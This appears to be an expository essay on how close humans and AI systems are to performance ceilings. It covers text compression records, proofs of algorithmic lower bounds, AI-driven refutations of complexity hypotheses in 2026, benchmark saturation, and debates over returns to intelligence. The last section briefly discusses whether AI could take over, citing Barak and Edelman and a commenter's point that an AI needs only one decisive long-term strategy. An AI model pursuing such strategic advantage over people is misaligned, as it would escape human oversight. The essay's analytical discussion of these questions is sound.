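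The Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. This is 5% smaller than the best result of 2019. Their page for the program, *fx2-cmix*, divides the total into an archive of 110,351,665 bytes and a compressor of 441,463 bytes. Competition has since grown. *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, a post in the prize's forum, mentions a 30-fold increase in the rate of entries, and *cmix-obias* describes a newer submission based on fx2-cmix.

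A separate ranking, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, uses the same file and also counts the decompression program toward the total size, but it allows more time and memory. The table combines results from both contests with one from Tsai (2026), who used a language model without additional training.

| Program | Total size, including program | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common general-purpose compressor | 322.6 MB | 2.58 |
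| Tsai's language model | about 180 MB | about 1.44 |
| phda9 (2019) | 116.7 MB | 0.93 |
| fx2-cmix (2024) | 110.8 MB | 0.89 |
| cmix v21 | 108.2 MB | 0.87 |
| nncp v3.2 | 107.3 MB | 0.86 |
| tufazip (2026) | 105.4 MB | 0.84 |

Tufazip, which He submitted in September 2026, saves most of the space that storing a model would take. It starts from a 4.33 MB network, expands it to 163 million parameters, and continues training it on the text during compression. The decompressor repeats exactly the same training on the text it has already restored, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain the final network. The program needs two high-end graphics processors and takes about a week to compress the text and another to decompress it, as Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*.

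By November 2026, a dozen compressors had beaten tufazip, all of them hybrids that combine a neural network with other methods. The best known upper bound for this file is therefore below 0.84 bits per byte.

Large pretrained models predict well but are too big for such contests. Tacconelli (2026) compressed the first 100 MB of the file to 0.94 bits per byte, compared with 1.17 for cmix. But the model's weights take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the original text. At a saving of 0.23 bits per byte, the model would have to compress about 17 GB of similar text to make up for its own size. The size of the weights matters in a contest with one file, though someone who already has the model and uses it on many files can ignore it.

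These records are better evidence about one file, enwik9, than about English in general. The file contains a lot of markup and many links, and the Hutter Prize rules allow programs that work only on that file. In a talk, *The Hutter Prize* (2026), Alex Fraser suggests that recent entries are probably overfitted to it. Slow progress is also only weak evidence that the limit is near, because the contest's restrictions on time, memory and program size rule out many methods that predict better.

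### Why nobody can prove that a program is the shortest

Shannon's limit is an average over everything a source might produce. For one particular file, the limit is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Awarded* notes that each new record moves closer to this unknown minimum. A contestant proves an upper bound by submitting a working program, but proving a lower bound is much harder.

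Testing every shorter program doesn't work in general, because some programs run forever and no method can identify all of them. No other method works either. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any file. We could build it into a new program that goes through all possible files in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bytes. If the new program were 100,000 bytes long, it would print a file that no program of that length can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist. Mahoney's book *Data Compression Explained* (2010) covers this problem in a section titled "Modeling is not computable".

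Gregory Chaitin extended the argument to proofs. A program could generate every proof from a fixed set of axioms until it found one showing that some particular file has a complexity of more than a million bytes, and then print that file. The axioms of ordinary mathematics and a program to check proofs fit into far less than a million bytes, so this would again be a short program printing a file that has no short program. If the axioms are sound, no such proof exists for any file, so nobody will ever prove from them that enwik9 needs more than a million bytes, which is less than 1% of the current record.

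A compressed file can be far larger than the shortest possible description of the data. An ordinary compressor needs about 3.32 bits for each digit of π, the same as for random digits, so the first billion digits take up about 415 MB. Yet a program of a few hundred bytes can print them all. English almost certainly has no such simple formula, but poor compression can't prove this.

The Hutter Prize's time limit makes the best possible entry computable. A judge could in principle run every program shorter than the record, stop each one after 50 hours and keep the shortest that prints the file, but there are about 2^886,000,000 programs to test.

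## Algorithms: speed limits that were proved and speed limits that were assumed

Computer scientists can prove that some tasks need a minimum number of steps, whereas nobody can prove that a large file can't be described much more briefly. They usually express running time as a formula in the size of the input, n, and ignore constant factors, so 5n² steps and 100n² steps both count as n². The formula describes how the work grows as inputs become very large, but it can be a poor guide to speed on inputs of ordinary size.

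Until autumn 2026, many accepted speed limits were unproved assumptions. AI systems then refuted several of them within about two months, and for two tasks they also proved the true limit.

### Sorting

Suppose a program has to sort n items and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items can be in n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 different orders, and the program has to tell all of these apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. In the worst case, every method therefore needs at least log2(n!) comparisons.

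Twelve items have 479,001,600 possible orders. Since 28 comparisons can distinguish about 268 million orders and 29 can distinguish about 537 million, the lower bound is 29 comparisons. The optimum is 30. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method in 1959 that sorts 12 items with 30 comparisons, and Mark Wells showed by computer search in 1965 that no method can do it with 29.

For large n, the bound is close to what ordinary programs achieve. Sorting a million items takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a standard method, never takes more than 18.95 million. An AI system that found a better way to choose comparisons could reduce merge sort's worst case by at most 2.5%.

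The proof covers only programs that sort by comparing items. Someone sorting n exam papers with marks from 0 to 100 can put each paper straight onto one of 101 piles, which takes about n steps and no comparisons between papers. A proved limit always applies to a particular *model*, a list of the operations a program may use.

### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two n×n matrices combines each row of one with each column of the other, which takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2×2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with only seven multiplications, though it needs more additions. Two years later, Shmuel Winograd proved that six multiplications are not enough.

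Saving one multiplication in eight matters because Strassen's method also works on blocks of numbers. A program can cut each large matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks using seven products, and compute each of those products the same way. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices then takes 7^10 (282 million) multiplications instead of 8^10 (1.07 billion). For n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.81.

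Researchers have not found the minimum for slightly larger matrices. By 2025, the best known method for 3×3 matrices used 23 multiplications, and the best proof showed that at least 19 are necessary. For 4×4 matrices, applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, treated the search for better methods as a one-player game and learned to play it in the style of AlphaZero. It found a method with 47 multiplications for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and an automatic test to select the best versions. Researchers had proved only that at least 34 multiplications are necessary, so neither result showed how much further the number could fall.

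Theorists mostly ask about the exponent, the power of n that sets how fast the work grows for very large matrices. It can't be below 2, because any method has to write down n² results. Decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in that answer, though he saw no strong argument for it.

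On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, including a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, plus an arbitrarily small amount. Lance Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rafael Pass soon found an independent proof, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote the method out explicitly. Three other researchers showed that this kind of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4, which left open whether a different kind could.

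On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier explains that the proof is by contradiction. Such a method could be used to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem.

Researchers had therefore overestimated how much improvement was possible. For 10,000×10,000 matrices, ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2 would reduce the work about 30-fold. Lowering it to 2.25, the lowest exponent any algorithm can have, reduces the work about threefold.

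The new theorem is of little use for small matrices. It also gives a lower bound for each size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, but for 2×2 matrices this comes to only three, and the true minimum is seven. The bound exceeds an older one of about 2.5n² only for matrices with more than 625 rows. So the theorem settles the growth rate but not the best method for multiplying 4×4 matrices.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

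For many problems, nobody could prove a useful limit, so computer scientists derived limits from a few unproved hypotheses. Such a limit, called a *conditional lower bound*, holds only if the hypothesis is true. The best-known hypothesis concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "x1 is true, or x4 is false, or x7 is true", each with at most three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values meets all of them.

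With n variables there are 2^n possible choices. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer that needs only about 1.618^n steps. For 100 variables, that is about 10^21 steps instead of 10^30. Later algorithms lowered the base to about 1.31, reducing the count for 100 variables to less than 10^12.

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, would limit this progress. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The base could fall from 1.31 to 1.2 or 1.1, but it could not get arbitrarily close to 1. Under a stronger version, SETH, which covers conditions with up to k parts, hardly any improvement on 2^n is possible when k is large. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a k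 for which no algorithm runs in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

In his course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) considered such hypotheses reasonable because, after more than 50 years of work, the best algorithms barely improved on trying every possibility.

A typical conditional bound concerns the *orthogonal vectors* problem. Given many lists of zeros and ones, a program has to find two lists that never have a 1 in the same place. The obvious method compares every pair, so N lists take about N² steps. To show that this is hard to beat, theorists translate k-SAT into the problem:

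1. Split the n variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible settings.
2. For each setting, write a list with one entry per condition: 0 if the setting already meets the condition, 1 if it doesn't.
3. A setting of the first half and a setting of the second solve the formula together exactly when no condition has a 1 in both lists.

Each side now has about N = 2^(n/2) lists. An algorithm that found a matching pair in N^1.8 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.9n) steps for every k, which SETH rules out. If SETH is true, comparing every pair is close to the best possible method.

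### What fell in October 2026

On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Since √log n grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c > 0. The algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k and also counts the solutions. It refutes SETH too, because SETH implies ETH.

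Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

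Two more assumed speed limits were disproved in the same month. *3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given integers add up to zero, and *all-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), reports that Anthropic found faster algorithms for both. The table shows what happened to these limits and to some that depended on ETH or SETH.

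| Problem | Assumed limit | Based on | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(cn) for some c > 0 | ETH itself | False |
| 3SUM with n integers | about n² | its own conjecture | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths, n points | about n³ | its own conjecture | False for integer distances: n^2.9995 is enough |
| Finding k people in a network of n who all know one another | n to a power proportional to k | ETH | Lost its support |
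| Orthogonal vectors, n lists | about n² | SETH | Lost its support |
| Edit distance between two texts of length n | about n² | SETH | Lost its support |

Fortnow points out that a limit may still be true after it loses its support. Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one text into another. Computing it for two texts of length n may still take about n² steps in the worst case, but the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is no longer a reason to believe that it does.

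Some of the improvements are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM algorithm would save about 1.6% of the work if its constant factors were no worse than the old method's. It would not halve the work until the list had about 2^1250 numbers. Gasarch suggests replacing the disproved conjectures with weaker ones, such as a limit of n^1.5 for 3SUM and n^2.5 for shortest paths, and jokes that these will last only until an AI beats them.

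The evidence for the old conjectures had always been thin. In a draft from about 2024, which he published with the same post, Gasarch's main reason for believing them was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved efficiently, has more support because an efficient algorithm for SAT would also solve every other problem of that kind, including tens of thousands that people have studied. A faster algorithm for 3SUM would speed up only about 15 to 20 others.

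In October, OpenAI proved one of the disputed assumptions, the *unique games conjecture*, which implies limits on how well efficient programs can approximate an optimum. For example, suppose a museum wants to guard all its corridors by placing guards at as few junctions as possible. A simple method always finds a solution with at most twice the necessary number of guards, and the conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee a fixed factor below two. Because of the proof, this limit now depends only on P ≠ NP. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow had named both SETH and unique games as strong assumptions that nobody could be completely confident about, though he thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon.

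### What still stands

The bounds for sorting and for 2×2 matrices do not depend on ETH, so they still hold. P versus NP is also still open. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove P = NP, but the new algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial.

The refutation does not help with the travelling salesman problem either. The best algorithms with a worst-case guarantee still take about 2^n steps for n cities, as Fortnow notes, because the translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. One natural translation has a variable for each combination of a city and a place in the tour. Fifty cities then become 2,500 variables, and even a greatly improved search over that many variables can take far longer than 2^50 steps. The same obstacle applies to *subset sum*, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. The best algorithms for it take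 about 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers.

### A limit that moved only in theory

OpenAI's algorithm gives no speedup on any formula that a computer could store. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size below which the algorithm just tries every possibility. For the version with the best running time, that size is 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), a number with 39,457 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. For the simpler version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. On all realistic inputs, the algorithm that refuted ETH is therefore slower than the one from 1985.

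Other versions of the algorithm may have lower thresholds, but the formula itself makes a large speedup unlikely for ordinary inputs. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2. Even if the constant hidden in the formula were 1, the exponent would be only 3% smaller than for exhaustive search.

Programs that solve SAT problems in practice work differently. They pick a value for one variable, deduce what follows, and continue until they find a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, they work out which choices caused it, add a condition that forbids that combination, and return to an earlier choice. This method, *conflict-driven clause learning*, can take exponential time on some formulas, but it often solves industrial problems with millions of variables because their structure lets the program skip most of the search. Fortnow predicts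 in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the ETH algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

Even while people believed ETH, it was a poor guide to how much room was left for improvement in practice, because it concerned the hardest formulas of each size. Most formulas that engineers need to solve are much easier.

Computer scientists call an algorithm *galactic* if it beats its rivals in speed only on inputs too large to occur in practice. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) judges that most, but not all, of AI's recent algorithmic discoveries are galactic.

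### Multiplying integers and the Fourier transform

Schoolchildren learn to multiply two n-digit numbers using n² single-digit multiplications. For 1234 × 5678, the 16 products give column totals of 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652.

Buterin uses this example to explain a faster way to find the columns. A program treats each number's digits as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's values at eight points. It multiplies the two values at each point, then converts the eight products back into the columns. Apart from the conversions to and from values, which are *Fourier transforms*, this needs only eight multiplications. Converting N values directly takes about N² steps, but the *fast Fourier transform* (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. Phones, medical scanners and audio software use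 it constantly.

In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible time for multiplying integers is n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that fast in 2019, so many people thought the problem was essentially finished. OpenAI's October release then included algorithms below n log n for both integer multiplication and the Fourier transform. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new time as n · (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". Even for numbers with a trillion digits, a change that small would save far less than a billionth of the work. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes the FFT as beaten only in a very theoretical sense.

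An improvement that small still disproves the conjecture, but it shows almost nothing about where the real limit is. After the October algorithms, the true minimum could still have been just below n log n or close to n.

On 24 November, OpenAI showed that the minimum number of operations for the Fourier transform is N · √(log N), up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. A new construction achieves this count, and a matching lower bound rules out substantially fewer operations. The FFT takes N · log N operations, ignoring constant factors. For a million values, log N is about 20 and √(log N) about 4.5, so the FFT was about 4.5 times slower than the optimum, which nobody had known in the 61 years since its publication.

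The theorem applies to *linear circuits*, in which every operation is a weighted sum of two numbers, each an input or an earlier result, and the weights can be any constants (Maier 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that if the constants can't exceed a fixed size, a circuit for the ordinary complex Fourier transform needs on the order of N log N operations. That bound still holds, so any faster circuit has to use constants that grow with N. Large constants can magnify rounding errors, which is one reason to doubt that real software can achieve the 4.5-fold saving. The model also leaves out the time a computer takes to move data in and out of memory.

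The lower bound does not carry over to integer multiplication, because a program that multiplies integers may use operations other than weighted sums and need not use a Fourier transform. The theorem therefore does not provide a new limit for integer multiplication to replace the old one, which no longer holds.

### Proving that nothing faster exists

To refute an assumed speed limit, an AI system needs to find only one faster algorithm. Proving a new limit is usually much harder, because the proof has to cover every algorithm in the model of computation, including ones nobody has thought of. Aaronson was more surprised by the lower bound for matrix multiplication than by the value of the exponent. He had not expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

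Another lower bound came a day before the results on matrices and Fourier transforms. The *determinant* of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the two differ only in the determinant's minus signs. Programs can calculate the determinant of an n×n matrix in a number of steps that grows polynomially with n, but nobody had found such a method for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no such method can be built from additions and multiplications. This settles a 1970s conjecture by Leslie Valiant, which theorists regard as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

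Anthropic's new lower bound, exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, is still far below the running time of the best known methods. If c were 1, a 1,000×1,000 matrix would need at least about 500,000 operations, whereas the best methods take about 2^1000. The proof rules out polynomial time, but the true minimum could be almost anywhere between those two numbers.

Experts disagree about whether such proofs bring P versus NP closer to being solved. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow wrote that he did not expect a person or a machine to find one in his lifetime. He sees no good way to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, as a proof would have to do.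 The November theorems cover only programs limited to weighted sums or ordinary arithmetic on the inputs, which are much easier to analyse than programs in general. However, a reader replied to Fortnow that ruling out every possible arrangement of spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, and mathematicians eventually proved which arrangement is densest.

Even an answer to whether P equals NP might not determine what computers can do in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, existing solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

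## What the distances say about how much room is left

The table shows how far the best human and the best AI system or program are from the ceiling on one task from each of the eight cases. The rows use different units, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Kind of ceiling | Best human | Best AI or program | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Proved optimum | About 1 in 400 (Tinsley) | None that lose the game | Moves that change the result |
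| Connect Four | Proved optimum | Not measured | Less than 10 | Elo points below perfect play |
| Chess endings | Proved optimum, up to seven pieces | About 1% when half the legal moves are errors | 0.0004% with four pieces, 0.028% in a hard five-piece ending | Share of moves that are errors |
| Go, full board | Unknown | About two stones behind KataGo | Unknown | Handicap stones |
| Limit hold'em | Proved optimum (zero exploitability) | At least 87 (top fifth of volunteers) | 0.986 | Thousandths of a big blind per hand |
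| Shortest tours | Proved optimum, or a bound on the largest maps | A few percent with 10 to 20 points | 0% with 81,998 stops, at most 0.0471% with 1.9 million | Extra length |
| English text | Unknown, with an extrapolated floor near 0.46 | About 1.3 in total | About 0.54 in total | Bits per character |
| Matrix multiplication | Proved bound, reached | 0.12 | 0 | Excess in the exponent |

The figures for English are totals because nobody knows the entropy to subtract from them. The human figure for matrix multiplication is 2.371, the best exponent known before October 2026, minus the optimum of 2.25.

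### Where people stand

We can compare the rows by measuring how far people have come from a naive method toward the optimum. In limit hold'em, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The weakest fifth of the volunteers who played Cepheus lost 225 and the strongest fifth lost 87, so they had covered 70% and 88% of the distance.

In chess endings where half the legal moves are errors, random play errs 50% of the time, online amateurs 6.3% and top tournament players 1.0%. The amateurs have therefore covered 87% of the distance from random to perfect play, and the top players 98%. In endings where nine in ten legal moves are errors, the two groups have covered only 58% and 91%.

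Mathematicians had covered 84% of the distance from the textbook exponent for matrix multiplication, 3, to the optimum. For English text, random guessing takes 4.75 bits per character and people need about 1.3. The optimum is the text's entropy, which is somewhere between zero and the 0.85 bits that a language model needed for a new book. People have therefore covered between 73% and 88% of the distance from random guessing to the optimum, if the passages used to test people and the model were equally difficult.

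The best people therefore fall short of optimal performance by 2% to 27% in these tasks, and nobody knows the gap for full games of chess and Go. Perfect chess could be about 1,000 Elo points above Magnus Carlsen or more than 7,000. The percentages also depend on the unit. For 10,000×10,000 matrices, the last 16% of the exponent for matrix multiplication is a threefold difference in work.

The writer Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the range of human ability is narrow in absolute terms. Observers see every system below that range as equally bad, so they are surprised when a modest improvement takes a system from below the range to above it. In chess, how narrow the range looks depends partly on whether we count correct moves or errors. In positions where half the available moves are errors, amateurs choose a correct move only about five percentage points less often than top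 players, which fits Gwern's claim, but they make six times as many errors.

An AI system may also lack a single place in the human range. A commenter on the forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* proposes two measurements: the highest-ranked person the system beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. These two people would have similar ranks for a consistent player, but their ranks are far apart for KataGo, which beats professionals yet lost most of its games to a much weaker player who knew its blind spot.

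### When a score stops rising

A test score can flatten even while each new version of a model cuts errors by the same factor, though forecasters often read the flattening as a sign that progress is ending. Suppose a model gets 40% of a test wrong, and each new version halves the errors. The scores are 60%, 80%, 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, so the gains shrink from 20 points to 1.25.

Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the errors, and so halves the corrections a reviewer has to make. If we treat each question as an opponent and apply the Elo formula, this step adds 122 points, about as much as going from 50% to 67%, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 7.

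Ratings can also level off near perfect play. The blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) describes a hypothetical match in which a perfect player beats a nearly perfect one 12–0, with 123,765 draws. By the Elo formula, they are about 0.03 points apart. A rating list would show no difference, even though the nearly perfect player loses about once in 10,000 games.

A test's maximum score can also be far below the best possible performance on the task. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. It also solved the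 one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

These scores are not all from the same version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 60% on the original 48 problems. If models' scores had levelled off there, readers could have mistaken errors in the answer key for a limit on the models. The revised tier has 41 problems, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one.

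The same model scored far below the maximum on unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer could check. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

Progress in mathematics continued after scores on Tier 4 reached their ceiling. Less than a month later, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models. Stronger, unreleased models did much of this work, so it doesn't show how far Astra itself could have gone.

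A steep curve is equally poor evidence that the ceiling is far away. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve. Suppose a quantity on such a curve starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. With a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 31.0 after five years, and with a ceiling of 10,000 it reaches 31.9. Few real measurements are precise enough to distinguish the two. The difference is clear after ten years, when the values are 506 and 929, but by then the first curve is halfway to its ceiling.

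### Do low ceilings mean small returns to intelligence?

The best programs plan ordinary delivery routes so well that a more intelligent planner could save almost nothing. Some writers think much of the world is like this.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at work such as engineering, where others can judge each result on its own merits. They expect a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy, such as running a company or a country, because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for example, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement adds only the same amount. Beyond some horizon, even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule.

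Barak and Edelman use Swedish army entrance tests as evidence about people. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above, yet earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast reasoning were the key to leadership, most leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

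The same data also give some support to the opposite conclusion. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85. But all these groups are close together compared with the gap that forecasters worry about, so we can infer little from the data about a system far outside the human range.

Commenters on the essay raised two other objections. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, and that a general tendency toward diminishing returns does not rule out finding one. Another doubted that science is short-term work. For example, Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

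Barak and Edelman also expected that AI would be hard to train on long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a program gets through 100 steps 37% of the time but through 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. OpenAI now lists it among the main lines of research behind GPT-6 Astra, which does professional work on a computer. The obstacle was therefore less general than it seemed, though this doesn't show that AI can be trained on tasks that last for years.

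François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that no intelligence is truly general and that its surroundings limit what it can achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagree on three main points:

- *Generality.* Chollet cites a theorem that no method beats random guessing when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that nearly all of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world has many. A rule that learns a coin's bias does well with every biased coin and loses very little with a fair one.
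- *Exceptional people.* Chollet observes that people with very high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all nearly alike. The fact that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets was no evidence that people couldn't. He adds that AlphaGo Zero, learning only from self-play, passed all human knowledge of Go in three days.
- *Bottlenecks.* Chollet argues that science advances at a steady rate despite ever better tools, because other parts of the system hold it back. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human institutions.

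Yudkowsky is right that the theorem has little bearing on a world with patterns. The Go example shows that the best human performance is not the limit of what is possible. But Go offers unlimited practice and a definite result at the end of every game, and scientific research rarely offers either.

Yudkowsky and Epoch AI are closest on bottlenecks. Yudkowsky guesses that running the minds of AI researchers 1,000 times faster might speed up AI progress by only 50 times, which is what would happen if about 2% of the work couldn't go any faster. If 20% couldn't, progress would speed up at most fivefold, however fast the researchers thought. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says automated research could plausibly improve AI very quickly, but questions whether a shortage of skilled workers is what holds back other technologies. The size of any speed-up depends mostly on how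 much of the work can't go faster, which nobody has measured well.

Another argument for small returns comes from the theory of algorithms. The writer Ramez Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself.

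Gwern replies more generally that hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. The travelling salesman problem is hard to solve exactly in the worst case, yet programs find nearly optimal tours even on very large maps. An AI can also use faster hardware or change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes on the floor. Some assumed limits may also be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis was.

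Small improvements can also have large effects. Suppose a delivery company earns 100 and spends 97, half of it on driving. Cutting driving by 1.5% saves about 0.73 and raises profit by 24%. In chess, Gwern calculates that the best engine of 2016 would have an expected score of 94% against Carlsen at his peak, which implies it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. That calculation ignores draws, but a match still magnifies a small advantage.

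These examples depend on competition or thin margins. Someone driving one van for pleasure gains nothing from shortening a 1,000-kilometre route by 143 metres. A low ceiling limits how much intelligence can add to a task, measured in the task's own unit, but the value of that improvement also depends on who else is competing and what the result affects.

### Estimates from physical limits

Another approach starts from physics and estimates how far AI could progress before it met a physical or practical limit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, measures the remaining room in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were additional computing power. It estimates about 12 factors of ten from software, 6 from chip technology and 5 from chip production, for a total of about 23. If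 solar panels in space could capture all of the sun's energy, the estimate for chip production would rise to 14 and the total to about 32.

The software estimate compares AI with the brain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 arithmetic operations and assumed, before GPT-6 existed, that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would be five factors of ten less efficient. Forethought then adds four to ten more factors of ten, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best possible design. The total is 9 to 15 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

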